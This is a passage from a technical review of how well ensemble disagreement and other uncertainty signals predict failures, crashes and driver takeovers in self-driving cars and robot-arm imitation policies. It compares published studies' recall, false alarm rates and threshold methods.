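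In the tests with faulty models, the car left the road because its own network was badly trained, while the ensemble consisted of sound networks processing images of a familiar track in sunshine. Those networks could have disagreed mainly because of the camera's view of the road. When a car drifts towards the edge, its camera records the road from positions and angles that a good driver rarely gets into, and the recovery examples in the training data would have covered only some of these. The alarm is therefore useful for detecting that the car is in an unusual position, but it cannot show that the driving network was uncertain. Yet Grewal and colleagues take dropout's high recall on the faulty models as a sign that it measures internal model uncertainty well.

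This also explains why the alarm often comes late. If disagreement depends on the car's position, it can rise only after the steering has started to go wrong. SelfOracle detects only unusual images, and its recall on the faulty models fell from 82% at one second to 41% at three, so the ensembles reacted to a bad position earlier than it did.

The bad-weather recordings come from drives by a single network, so they don't show how the car would have driven on the average of the members' outputs. That average might have kept the car on the road where the single network failed, but an alarm at that point would still be counted as correct. The average could also have led to a crash somewhere else, perhaps when all the members agreed, and the recordings would not include that crash.

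Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, warn that a controller's uncertainty on images recorded by another controller may be a poor guide to its behaviour on the road. Each image depends on all the steering that came before it, so the controller being tested may hardly ever reach the recorded situations when it drives itself. They prefer to let each controller drive and track its uncertainty as it approaches trouble.

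### Networks scored on their own crashes

An earlier study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018), did let the monitored network drive. It used the same simulator, at about 15 miles per hour, with two networks similar to DAVE-2. One network output a steering angle directly. The other chose between 200 quarter-degree intervals and gave each a probability. The study estimated uncertainty from 128 dropout passes per image rather than an ensemble.

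For the first network, they used the variance of the predicted angles, the usual measure for ensembles. In each of 200 images, they drew a straight line at the predicted angle, about three seconds of travel long, and checked by hand whether the car would stay on the road. The variance separated safe from unsafe angles only a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.64.

For the second network, the best measure was mutual information, which uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

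mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

If one pass gives 100% to a left turn and the next gives 100% to a right turn, each prediction has an entropy of zero, but their average is 50% for each direction, which has an entropy of 0.69. The mutual information is the difference, 0.69. If both passes give each direction 50%, the average has the same entropy as the individual predictions and the mutual information is zero. The measure is therefore high when the passes contradict each other, and uncertainty that they all share does not raise it. On the 200 images it had an AUROC of 0.77.

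The researchers then let the car drive until it crashed and recorded the uncertainty a set number of seconds earlier, as well as during moments of normal driving. Mutual information worked best three seconds before the crash, where one threshold caught 73% of the crashes but also flagged 28% of the normal moments. That gives a Youden's index (recall minus the false alarm rate) of 0.45, about halfway between guessing and a perfect monitor.

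These scores look poor next to those of Grewal and colleagues, but the test was harder in two ways. First, the network crashed up to once per lap without any bad weather or deliberate faults, so crashes and safe moments came from the same conditions and the monitor couldn't succeed by detecting snow. Second, the signal came from the network that was steering. However, the researchers call their results preliminary, they chose the threshold on the same data, and they don't state how many crashes the scores are based on.

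They also list when the uncertainty first crossed the threshold in the first five crashes. The times range from 3.5 to 7.5 seconds before impact. Most of these early crossings could be false alarms that happened to come before a crash, because the threshold flags 28% of normal moments. Even if only one value per second were independent, a safe stretch of seven seconds would contain at least one crossing about 90% of the time (1 − 0.72⁷ ≈ 0.90).

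### Four seconds before a crash in CARLA

Filos and colleagues tested an ensemble that was itself driving, in CARLA, a more detailed simulator with towns and traffic. All the networks learned from a rule-based autopilot in one town, then drove in CARNOVEL, a set of scenes absent from that town. These scenes include roundabouts, hills, unusually angled turns and a busy town. The ensemble attempted each of the 27 routes ten times.

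Each member of the ensemble rates possible paths, and the cautious version takes the path whose lowest rating is highest. It completed 87% of the unusual turns and 42% of the roundabouts, compared with 74% and 20% for a single network of the same kind. A version that uses the average rating did about as well as the cautious one, at 84% and 38%. These results suggest that the ratings of several members contain useful information about failure, but the gain may come from combining several networks rather than from using their disagreement.

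Filos and colleagues tested disagreement as a warning by collecting 50 scenes per model that led to a crash and recording the uncertainty four seconds before each crash. They conclude that the variance of the ensemble's ratings "serves as a useful detector", while a single network's own rating of its path did not detect the crashes. They show the comparison in a figure. They also define a "detection score", the correlation between uncertainty and driving infractions, but give no value for it in the text or the appendix tables. The appendix reports success rates, infractions per kilometre and distances driven, but no recall or false alarm rate to compare with the Udacity results.

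Every CARNOVEL scene was unfamiliar by design, so, as with the snowy laps, high variance before a crash could reflect the unfamiliar road alone. The cautious version got through about 21 of its 50 roundabout attempts without an infraction. The text does not report the variance in those attempts, which would have shown whether disagreement distinguishes roundabout attempts that end in a crash from those that don't.

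The 50 crashes also differed between models, because each model's crashes came from its own driving. The cautious planner already avoids paths that any member rates poorly, which would rule out many of the paths with the most disagreement. Its remaining crashes are therefore a selected sample, and a monitor might do better or worse on the crashes of a less cautious car.

Filos and colleagues cite the 2018 dropout study and two studies of how quickly drivers react to unexpected events to support the four-second interval. But in the dropout study, the signal was most useful at three seconds, in a different simulator and at 15 miles per hour. Four seconds is easier to justify as the time a driver needs than as the moment when disagreement peaks. Measuring the variance at a single moment also doesn't show whether it was higher or lower before and after, and so whether an alarm would have sounded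 earlier or too late.

In another experiment, each alarm triggered a request for a demonstration from CARLA's autopilot, which was then used to train the car's driving model. Success on the hardest scenes rose with the number of demonstrations. This shows that the demonstrations were useful for training, but not how many of the requests prevented a crash or whether requests at random moments would have helped as much.

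### Stopping the car when uncertainty rises

The 2019 study by Michelmore and colleagues comes closest to a real handoff, because the car braked when its uncertainty rose. The study again used a single network and sampled many slightly different versions of it. The main test placed the car 40 metres from an obstacle in the CARLA simulator, where averaging a left swerve and a right swerve would steer the car straight into the obstacle.

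The main signal was decision confidence, the share of sampled versions of the network whose output was close to the chosen action. The car slowed down and alerted the operator when confidence fell below 70%, and braked and asked the operator to take over when it fell below 60%. High mutual information alone also made the car slow down. In unfamiliar conditions, the estimated probability of staying safe rose from 0.00 without this system to 0.90 with it, each with an error margin of 0.05. In the conditions the network had trained on, the car stayed safe and never stopped to ask for help.

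These estimates rest on far more runs than a single lap in sunny weather. The researchers' formula for the error margin requires about 740 simulated runs for a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence. But the runs all repeat one narrow situation, and the researchers set their thresholds to catch a rise in uncertainty they had already seen as the car approached the obstacle.

Without the system, nearly every run in unfamiliar conditions ended in a collision, so almost no stops in those conditions could have been unnecessary. A car that stopped whenever its surroundings looked unfamiliar would have scored at least as well. About one run in ten was still unsafe with the system, even though there was only one kind of obstacle and the thresholds were chosen for it.

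## Does disagreement predict collisions and takeovers in real vehicles?

There is much less evidence from real vehicles than from simulators. No road study appears to have reported the precision or recall of ensemble disagreement for predicting collisions, takeovers or disengagements. Researchers have tested disagreement, or dropout in its place, on a few small vehicles in laboratories and found it somewhat useful. They have also recorded thousands of takeovers in ordinary cars, but have used them to test other predictors. Those recordings show how hard takeovers are to predict by any method, and why a takeover is a poor proxy for a control failure.

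### Slowing down when the networks disagree

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, let a tenth-scale radio-controlled car and a small quadrotor drone learn to avoid obstacles by trial and error. Each vehicle used five networks, and each network learned from its own bootstrap sample of the vehicle's past drives or flights. A network receives a camera image and a planned sequence of movements lasting up to two seconds, and outputs a score for how likely a collision is. The logistic function, L(y) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ), turns this score into a probability. The planner uses a pessimistic version:

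cautious collision probability = L(mean score + λ × standard deviation of the scores)

A mean score of −2 corresponds to a 12% chance of collision. With λ = 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the estimate to 18%, and one of 3 raises it to 73%. Kahn and colleagues measure the spread before applying the logistic function because it flattens differences near 0 and 1, where even strong disagreement would hardly show. The planner then multiplies the estimate by the square of the speed, so it penalizes fast plans heavily when the networks disagree. The vehicle slows down or picks another path, but it never raises an alarm or hands over control.

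The car went through two training runs with this rule and two without it, each with about 200 drives of at most five seconds. With the rule, the car had 13% fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 metres per second, which is half its target speed, and it drove about as fast overall. By the end of training, both versions completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision. With only two runs per version, the 13% difference could be due to chance.

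The drone flew five runs with each version. Kahn and colleagues report substantially fewer collisions when it took disagreement into account, especially at higher speeds. It also took longer to approach its target speed of 1.6 metres per second, so some of the improvement could come from flying slowly. They tested this explanation in simulation by replacing disagreement with a constant penalty. Small constants did not make the simulated drone any safer, and a large one made it safe but very slow, so disagreement did contain information about the surroundings. That simulation used 50 networks, while the real vehicles used only five because the calculations had to run in real time. Kahn and colleagues warn that so few networks often give inaccurate uncertainty estimates.

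The paper's main text does not report how often high disagreement came before a crash. The crash counts can't show this either, because once the vehicle slows down, as after a handoff, there is no way to know whether the original plan would have led to a crash. The drone's collision count is also uncertain, because a human pilot intervened whenever a crash seemed imminent, and the algorithm counted every intervention as a collision, even if the drone would have avoided it by itself. The networks also used dropout when making predictions, so the spread in those predictions did not come only from disagreement between separately trained networks.

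### From a simulated track to a real one

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) published counts of hits and false alarms for a physical car, although they used dropout instead of an ensemble and measured the uncertainty in a simulator. Their 1:16 scale Donkey Car drove at up to 1.4 metres per second around an 11-metre indoor track, and they built a simulated copy of the car and the track. They trained each of three types of steering network (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) once on simulated images and once on real ones. They degraded the camera images during driving, for example with blur, noise or artificial fog, and compared the outcome of the same disturbance in simulation and on the real track.

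In 86 cases, the simulated car completed its lap without leaving the road. The researchers tested whether its average uncertainty could predict which of these disturbances would make the real car fail. They flagged every case with above-median uncertainty.

| Network | Real failures flagged | Safe real laps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 14 of 16 | 4 of 21 |
| Chauffeur | 6 of 8 | 9 of 22 |
| Epoch | 1 of 1 | 8 of 18 |
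| Total | 21 of 25 | 21 of 61 |

Disagreement caught 21 of the 25 failures (84% recall), with 50% precision and a 34% false alarm rate, which gives a Youden's index of 0.50. Flagging the same number of cases at random would have caught about 12, so the signal helped. Most of the benefit came from DAVE-2, and the other two networks together had only nine failures. The high failure rate, 29%, also raised precision. If one lap in a thousand failed, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 0.2%.

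Stocco and colleagues wanted to save laboratory time, and for that purpose a false alarm only adds a test of about five minutes. They report a 5% rate of missed severe failures, in which the car leaves the track and cannot get back, if the unflagged tests are skipped. They appear to have calculated this rate by dividing the four missed failures by all 86 cases. The real car had 21 severe failures, so the method missed 19% of them.

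These scores are for forecasts about a whole lap. A high average can show that fog is difficult for the real car, but not at which bend the car will leave the track. Stocco and colleagues also measured dropout uncertainty on the physical car, but did not report whether it rose before that car failed.

Uncertainty values were higher on the physical car than in the simulator, even in normal driving. The difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch. An alarm threshold set in the simulator could therefore work for one network but trigger far too many false alarms for another, on the same car and track.

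A later study, *MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023), compared an ensemble with its own failure monitor on a small physical robot vehicle that follows a track. The study's monitor makes a simple change to the camera image and checks whether the steering responds as it should. For example, mirroring the image should change the sign of the steering angle but not its size. The warning score is the difference between the steering angle and the expected angle. This monitor needs one extra run of the steering network, compared with four for an ensemble of five.

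On the physical vehicle, MarMot identified up to 65% of external anomalies, such as fog, and all internal ones, such as networks trained on mislabelled data. Ayerdi and colleagues conclude that it matched or beat the ensemble, dropout and SelfOracle. These figures are for MarMot rather than the ensemble, and they count anomalies, which are not always failures.

Ayerdi and colleagues also found that some monitors' scores in normal driving did not follow any standard distribution. Grewal and colleagues had set their thresholds in simulation by fitting a Gamma distribution to such scores. Ayerdi and colleagues instead set each threshold in proportion to the highest score in the training data. This method doesn't assume a distribution, but operators can't use it to predict the false alarm rate.

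### Why a takeover is a poor label

Full-size cars rarely crash, and Stocco and colleagues note that testing their limits is expensive, dangerous and beyond the means of most academic groups. Takeovers are far more common and cars log them automatically, but they are an imperfect substitute for crashes because the log records only that the driver took control. The driver may have prevented a crash, or may have wanted to turn, disliked how the car was braking, acted out of habit or not trusted the system.

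Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with assistance systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. They sorted the takeovers by hand and removed those in which the driver was about to change lanes, turn or stop for something the system could not handle, such as a red light, and those in which the situation was unclear. This left 6,206 takeovers, or 38%. Even these are not all failures, because a driver may take over as soon as the car stops behaving the way they would like.

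A failure can also go unlogged if the driver is distracted and nothing happens to be in the car's way. Suppose drivers take over 100 times, ten of them because the car is about to fail, and overlook two other failures. A perfect failure monitor would raise 12 alarms. Scored against takeovers, it would have a recall of 10%, because it would raise no alarm for the other 90 takeovers, and a precision of 83%, because its two alarms for the overlooked failures would count as false.

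A monitor that recognises only junctions could score better than that, since drivers often take over there to turn or stop. The same effect could inflate an ensemble's score. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found higher variance at intersections and bends in a simulated town. Disagreement could therefore coincide with takeovers on real roads without predicting any failures. A fair test would have to compare junctions where the car needed help with junctions where it didn't.

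The time of a takeover is also ambiguous. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance switched off. If the takeover is timed from the switch-off, an alarm in that interval looks like a prediction even though the driver was already responding. The danger often peaked after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (how long the car would take to hit that vehicle if neither changed speed) was lowest in the five seconds after the switch-off rather than the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. An alarm that leaves the driver just enough time to take control may therefore come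 too late to prevent a collision.

### How predictable are takeovers?

The *BATON* benchmark (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the task a disagreement monitor would face. It contains 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 volunteers whose cars carried a device for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The recordings include 1,793 takeovers, and in nearly all of them openpilot had been steering while the car's own cruise control managed the speed. A predictor receives five seconds of data and estimates whether the driver will take over within the next three seconds. The test drivers do not appear in the training data.

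The task has two versions. In the first, the predictor can use the driver's pedal and steering inputs, so it can succeed by detecting a takeover that has already begun. In the second, those inputs are hidden and the predictor gets only recordings that end at least one second before the driver acts. The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the proportion of windows that are positive.

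| | Driver's inputs visible | Driver's inputs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in the test set | 217 | 92 |
| Share of windows followed by a takeover | 12.0% | 3.5% |
| Best AUPRC of the main models | 0.514 | 0.070 |
| Best recall at one false alarm an hour | 28% | 2% |

At one false alarm per hour, the best model caught 28% of takeovers when it could use the driver's inputs, but two of 92 when those inputs were hidden. Wang and colleagues also tried road and cabin video, the driver's posture and up to a minute of earlier data, but the AUPRC never rose above 0.070. They conclude that the recordings probably contain little information about what the driver will do, and that better models would not help much.

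A rate of one false alarm an hour suits this test set because the drives contain about 13 takeovers per hour. At that frequency, roughly four of every five alarms in the first version are correct. If the car needed help only once in 100 hours, a monitor with the same recall and false alarm rate would be right about once in 360 alarms.

None of these results test ensemble disagreement. The best models are collections of decision trees trained on recorded takeovers. Wang and colleagues average five versions of each, with different random seeds, but don't use the spread. They did test related signals by giving the tree model the predictions, uncertainty estimate and prediction errors of a separate network that forecast how the video would continue. With the driver's inputs visible, the AUPRC fell slightly, from 0.479 to between 0.452 and 0.460. With the inputs hidden, it fell from 0.056 to between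 0.043 and 0.049. The extra features didn't make takeovers easier to predict, but the uncertainty estimate came from a single network and was mixed with other information.

The benchmark also tests openpilot's own disengagement predictor. Openpilot's driving model outputs the probability that the assistance will disengage within each of several time spans. Wang and colleagues recovered these values from the original logs of 26 drives, five of them in the test set. On those five, the predictor had an AUPRC of 0.293, compared with 0.122 for guessing and 0.771 for the tree model. The comparison probably favours the tree model, which receives the driver's pedal and steering inputs directly. The five drives also contain only 30 takeovers and seem unusually easy to predict, since the same kind of tree model scored 0.479 on the full test set. When the driver's inputs were hidden, only three takeovers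 remained, too few for a conclusion. The predictor's probability comes directly from the driving model rather than from comparing several networks, so this is again not a disagreement result.

Some takeovers have a visible cause in the car's driving. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after they took over, then applied it to the moments before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the assistance system was closing in on the vehicle ahead more urgently than the model would have. An ensemble would detect such a case only if its members disagreed. If they had all learned to brake late, they could agree on a braking point that alarms the driver.

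### Wrong forecasts and crashes

Many self-driving systems forecast what other road users will do before they plan their own path, and these forecasts are easy to check against recorded traffic. In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained an ensemble of five networks to predict whether each road user would go straight, turn left, turn right or stop, using recordings from an intersection with traffic lights. They measured disagreement as mutual information and compared it with the ensemble's confidence, the average probability of the most likely manoeuvre. They repeated the test at two intersections that were not in the training data.

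| | Training intersection | Bulgarian intersection | US intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.148 |
| AUROC of disagreement for wrong forecasts | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.752 |
| AUROC of confidence for wrong forecasts | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.793 |

Disagreement rose at the unfamiliar intersections, as it should, but the ensemble's confidence identified wrong forecasts better at all three. At the training intersection, disagreement did only about as well as a single network's confidence, which had an AUROC between 0.858 and 0.867. A likely reason is that many mistakes happen because a road user could plausibly do either of two things, and mutual information leaves out uncertainty that all five networks share.

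Disagreement did better at finding large errors in predicted positions. Shao and colleagues discarded the most uncertain forecasts first and measured how quickly the average error fell, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to discarding at random and 1 to always discarding the worst forecast. The spread between the five networks' predicted paths scored 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the spread between the paths for different manoeuvres, which represents uncertainty about what the road user intends.

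No car acted on any of these forecasts, so the scores don't measure how often a wrong one would have caused a crash. Wrongly forecasting that a car will go straight may not matter if it turns away, but a much smaller error about a pedestrian at the kerb could be fatal. A correct forecast doesn't guarantee safety either, because the planner can still choose a bad path. Even errors in predicting a car's own steering are a weak guide to how well it drives. Stocco and colleagues cite simulator work in which networks with similar prediction errors differed substantially in driving quality. In their own tests, steering angles in normal driving were statistically indistinguishable between the simulated and physical cars, yet the physical car took sharper turns and corrected its course more often.

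The newer study of ensemble diffusion linked uncertainty to driving decisions only in simulation, where a safety rule that responded to high variance reduced collisions with other vehicles from 1.1 to 1.02 per kilometre on one benchmark. Shao and colleagues left both that link and tests on a physical vehicle to future work.

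## How well does disagreement pick out failing manipulation runs?

Ensemble disagreement has been a weak signal of failure in tests on robot arms. In one simulated test, it did little better than chance in three settings and much worse than chance in a fourth. In a later test on surgical tasks, it caught about a third of the failures with few false alarms. In both tests, the researchers used the ensemble as a baseline for their own monitor, so the exact scores deserve some caution. A robot arm can also often do the same job in several ways, so the networks' outputs can differ without any danger. Lane-keeping mostly avoids this problem.

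### Alarms and outcomes in Diff-DAgger

In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) trained ensembles of five diffusion policies on simulated tasks. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of planned movements. The tasks were stacking one cube on another, pushing a T-shaped block into position, and plugging in a charger. The pushing task had two versions. In one, all the demonstrations came from a single expert program that turns the block counter-clockwise. In the other, two expert programs alternated, one turning the block counter-clockwise and the other clockwise.

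The ensemble is designed to trigger a request for expert help when the variance of its actions is too high. For this test, Lee and colleagues only recorded whether it would have triggered a request, and let the policy continue. They trained each policy on few enough demonstrations that about half of its runs would fail, then ran it 100 times.

| Task | Failures with an alarm (recall) | Successes without an alarm | Youden's index | Recall expected from randomly timed alarms |
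|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 81% | 31% | 0.12 | 99% |
| Pushing, one expert | 100% | 11% | 0.11 | almost 100% |
| Pushing, two experts | 29% | 90% | 0.19 | 33% |
| Plugging | 22% | 27% | −0.51 | 99% |

In stacking, the alarm sounded in 81% of the failing runs but also in 69% of the successful ones. If half of the runs failed, a run that set off the alarm had a 54% chance of failing, barely above the 50% for all runs. With about 50 failures and 50 successes, the 12-point difference between the two alarm rates has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it could be due to chance.

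Plugging is the odd case because the alarm sounded in 73% of the successful runs and only 22% of the failing ones. Treating the absence of an alarm as the warning would have worked better. But one of the published numbers must be wrong. The paper's table gives an accuracy of 0.37 for this task, but accuracy is a weighted average of the share of failing runs with an alarm (0.22) and the share of successful runs without one (0.27), so it has to lie between those two values. If the accuracy is right and one of the rates is a misprint, Youden's index would be about −0.26 with half of the runs failing, which is still worse than chance.

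The last column of the table is a rough check for the effect of run length. In stacking, a failing run lasts until the limit of 250 steps, while the expert needs about 60 on average. An alarm that goes off at random moments therefore has about four times as long to go off in a failing run. If successful runs last as long as the expert's, its recall would be:

expected recall = 1 − (share of successes without an alarm)^(time limit / expert's duration)

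For stacking, this gives 1 − 0.31^(250/60.3), or 99%, compared with the ensemble's 81%. The policy may be slower than the expert, and alarms tend to cluster, both of which would lower the expected figure. But even if the policy took twice as long, randomly timed alarms would catch 91% of the stacking failures. The ensemble did not clearly beat this benchmark in any of the four settings.

Lee and colleagues report that their signal had a 39% higher F1 score than the baselines. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it has the same weakness as the F3 score of Grewal and colleagues. An alarm that never switches off scores 0.67 when half of the runs fail. The rates in the table give the ensemble F1 scores of about 0.65, 0.69, 0.42 and 0.23, so the permanent alarm scores higher in three of the four settings.

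The test may have understated how well the ensemble can detect failures. All the methods used the same threshold rule, with the same strictness and the same number of consecutive high scores before an alarm, and these settings may suit the researchers' own signal better than the ensemble's variance. The researchers also tested each method at only one threshold per task, so the scores don't show whether the ensemble would have done better at another.

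The threshold was set using the training data, where the ensemble members have already learned the right answers and probably agree more than they do anywhere else. It can therefore be too low for new scenes, which would explain why the alarm went off in most successful stacking runs. Training on few enough demonstrations to make half of the runs fail could also have caused false alarms, because the networks may disagree about ordinary scenes as well as dangerous ones.

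### When several actions are right

Lee and colleagues illustrate the main difficulty using a task in which a point must travel around a circle to reach a goal on the other side. Some demonstrations go clockwise and others counter-clockwise. The ensemble members agree along either path and disagree far from both, as they should. But they also disagree where the paths divide, with variance similar to that in an unfamiliar scene, even though that place is in the training data and either direction is safe.

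Suppose five members have to steer around an obstacle and choose −10, −10, −10, 10 and 10 degrees. Each angle would avoid the obstacle, and only their average, −2 degrees, might hit it. Yet their variance is 96, about twice as high as in the earlier example of a strange road.

More data does not remove this kind of disagreement, because a diffusion policy learns to produce both paths, whereas the networks of Pathak and colleagues converge on the average. A diffusion policy's output depends on the random noise it starts from, so a single policy can take the left path once and the right path the next time. Part of the variance among five diffusion policies therefore comes from this noise rather than from gaps in what they have learned.

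Forks can cause false alarms or missed alarms, depending on how common they are in the training data. Rare forks hardly affect the threshold, so each one sets off the alarm. If forks are common, they push the threshold up. In the pushing task, Lee and colleagues set the threshold at the level that only 2% of the training examples exceeded. If 5% of those examples were forks with high variance, the threshold would fall within the range of their variances. An unfamiliar scene would then have to cause more disagreement than an ordinary fork to set off the alarm.

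The two pushing experiments fit this explanation. With one expert, the alarm sounded in every failing run and in 89% of successful ones. Adding a second expert who turned the block the other way cut the false alarm rate to 10%, but recall fell to 29%. Lee and colleagues attribute the missed failures to high variance in the training data, which made the ensemble insensitive to unfamiliar scenes.

However, this cannot be the whole reason for the ensemble's poor results. Even with one expert, the monitor could barely tell failing runs from successful ones (Youden's index was 0.11, compared with 0.19 with two experts). Adding the second expert mostly changed which errors the monitor made.

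The errors also affected training. When Lee and colleagues used the alarms to decide when an expert should step in and demonstrate, the resulting policies were often worse than policies trained on the same number of demonstrations collected in advance. For pushing with two experts and camera images, the success rate was 58% with the alarms and 91% with demonstrations collected in advance. For plugging, the rates were 53% and 68%, while in stacking the alarms made little difference. The researchers suspect that missed failures were the cause, because a robot that gets far off course before the expert takes over yields less useful demonstrations. In one plugging run, the ensemble raised no alarm before time ran out.

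### Diffusion loss

The researchers' own signal, diffusion loss, needs only one policy. A diffusion policy learns by taking a demonstrated plan, adding random noise and trying to work out what was added. At run time, the monitor repeats this exercise with the plan that the policy has just produced:

1. It adds random noise to the plan, 256 times with different noise and in different amounts.
2. For each noisy version, the network makes the same kind of prediction that it made in training.
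3. The average squared error of these predictions is the warning score.
4. An alarm sounds if the score exceeds almost all of the scores from the training data, for up to three checks in a row, depending on the task.

The error should be low if the plan resembles what the expert did in similar situations. Both ways around the circle meet that condition, so having to choose between them doesn't raise the score. The method also avoids running five policies. In the stacking task, it took about a fifth as long as the ensemble to choose and check an action.

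A low loss doesn't guarantee a good plan, because the same network both produces the plan and scores it. If the network has learned something wrong, it may assign a low loss to its own mistake. The evidence for diffusion loss comes from the people who proposed it, and two later comparisons of failure monitors, FAIL-Detect and FIPER, left it out. The published method works only with diffusion policies, and many newer policies use flow matching, a related technique with a different training objective.

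### Signals from a single policy

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on simulated and real robot arms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER. Both methods set their thresholds using only successful runs, because it is hard to collect examples of every way a robot can fail. Neither paper tests an ensemble.

The table shows the main signals and their average results in the FIPER study, which covers three simulated and two real tasks. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the time limit.

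| Signal | What it measures | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | Distance between the current observation and the nearest group of familiar ones | 61% | 9% |
| logpZO | How unlikely the observation is, compared with those in successful runs | 69% | 35% |
| RND on observations | Error of a network that has learned to imitate a fixed random network on familiar observations | 67% | 18% |
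| RND on actions | The same idea, applied to the robot's planned actions | 62% | 34% |
| STAC | How far successive plans contradict each other where they overlap in time | 68% | 42% |
| Action-chunk entropy | How widely the plans of one policy are scattered | 74% | 25% |
| FIPER | RND on observations and action-chunk entropy, both above their thresholds | 78% | 30% |

Most of these signals measure something different from disagreement. LogpZO, for example, uses a network trained to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a known distribution. The network tends to turn an unfamiliar observation into values too large for that distribution, and the score is the sum of their squares. The score does not use the robot's planned actions, so it can raise an alarm about an unfamiliar scene that the policy would have handled well.

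Action-chunk entropy comes closest to ensemble disagreement, but it uses many plans sampled from one policy. The monitor divides the space of possible positions into small cells, counts how many plans fall into each and calculates the entropy of these shares. If four of eight plans for a sideways movement go to −10 and four go to 10, the variance is 100 and the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans go to −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7, each in its own cell, the variance falls to 21 but the entropy rises to 3 bits. Entropy is the more useful warning here because it is higher for the policy with no clear plan, while variance is higher for the harmless choice between two plans. An ensemble could use entropy too, but five plans are too few to fill many cells.

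Requiring both of FIPER's signals to exceed their thresholds avoids many false alarms about strange but harmless scenes. When either signal alone could trigger an alarm, balanced accuracy fell from 78% to 53%, because the monitor flagged 95% of the successful runs.

### Thresholds from successful runs

The usual method for setting these thresholds is conformal prediction. Its simplest form is the rule described earlier, which puts the threshold at or near the highest score from several successful runs. Its limit on false alarms holds only if new successful runs resemble the recorded ones.

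Scores often rise and fall with the stage of the task, so Xu and colleagues let the threshold change over time. They split the successful runs into two groups, using one to compute the average score at each moment and the other to measure how far a normal run's score can stray from that average. The alarm sounds when a run's score rises above the resulting band.

FIPER's results show how far the actual false alarm rate can exceed the chosen one. Averaged over target rates between 1% and 10%, FIPER caught 91% of the failures but also flagged 35% of the successful runs. Its threshold treats each moment separately, so it doesn't limit false alarms over a whole run. With a band like that of Xu and colleagues, which sets such a limit, the false alarm rate was still 16%. One reason is that the limit is guaranteed only under ordinary conditions, and many of the test runs had changed objects or starting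 positions.

The stricter band also delayed the average alarm from 30% to 47% of the time limit and lowered recall to 72%. Balanced accuracy was 78% with both bands, so that score alone does not distinguish an early alarm that often interrupts good runs from a later one that misses more failures.

The published accuracy scores are probably a little too high. FIPER scores its own method and its rivals using the time-window length and threshold type that worked best across the test environments. Its two real tasks had only 20 test runs each, with ten more for setting the thresholds. FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy of 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots is an average of the best signal's score in each setting, and nobody could know in advance which signal that would be.

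The detection times are measured from the start of the attempt, so they don't show how long before the failure the alarm came. Xu and colleagues found that their better signals usually raised the alarm before an average successful run would have ended, but that could still be late in an attempt that goes wrong in its first seconds. An early alarm also isn't necessarily a good forecast. PCA-kmeans raised the alarm after 9% of the time limit on average because it flagged about three quarters of the successful runs as well.

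### Why were ensembles left out?

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out ensembles. Training and running several policies takes more resources, and RND did better than ensembles in earlier work, a result FIPER also mentions. But that work was about detecting unfamiliar inputs, not failures.

Computing time is a stronger argument against training an ensemble than against running one. Xu and colleagues did test STAC, which samples 256 plans at every step and took 1.45 seconds each time, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO. They had to omit STAC from their tests on real robots because it was so slow. An ensemble of five needs only five plans per step, but it requires training five policies first. Leaving ensembles out may have been a sensible use of computing time, but it means we can't tell from either study whether disagreement is better or worse than the newer signals.

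### A surgical test that included an ensemble

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, using a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. The robot picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post in simulation, and it pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a shunt (a small tube) in the laboratory. The test set contains 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones.

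Huang and colleagues used an ensemble of three policies. Following the method of Thompson and colleagues, they based its warning score on the change in the policies' disagreement about where the instrument should go. They set the threshold for each task using the highest score from 19 successful runs, which should give a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

Their own monitor is a world model, a network that learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image should change in response to the robot's commands. It raises an alarm when the image doesn't change as expected. The table compares it with the ensemble and with logpZO. The results for the two visual monitors use the camera on the robot's wrist. Each of the three monitors raised false alarms in two of the 80 successful runs.

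| Type of failure | Failed runs | Caught by ensemble | Caught by logpZO | Caught by world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor or lost grasp | 90 | 76% | 59% | 97% |
| Wrong position | 50 | 6% | 86% | 82% |
| Disturbance in the scene | 80 | 31% | 56% | 99% |
| Camera or movement fault | 100 | 7% | 57% | 99% |
| All | 320 | 32% | 62% | 96% |

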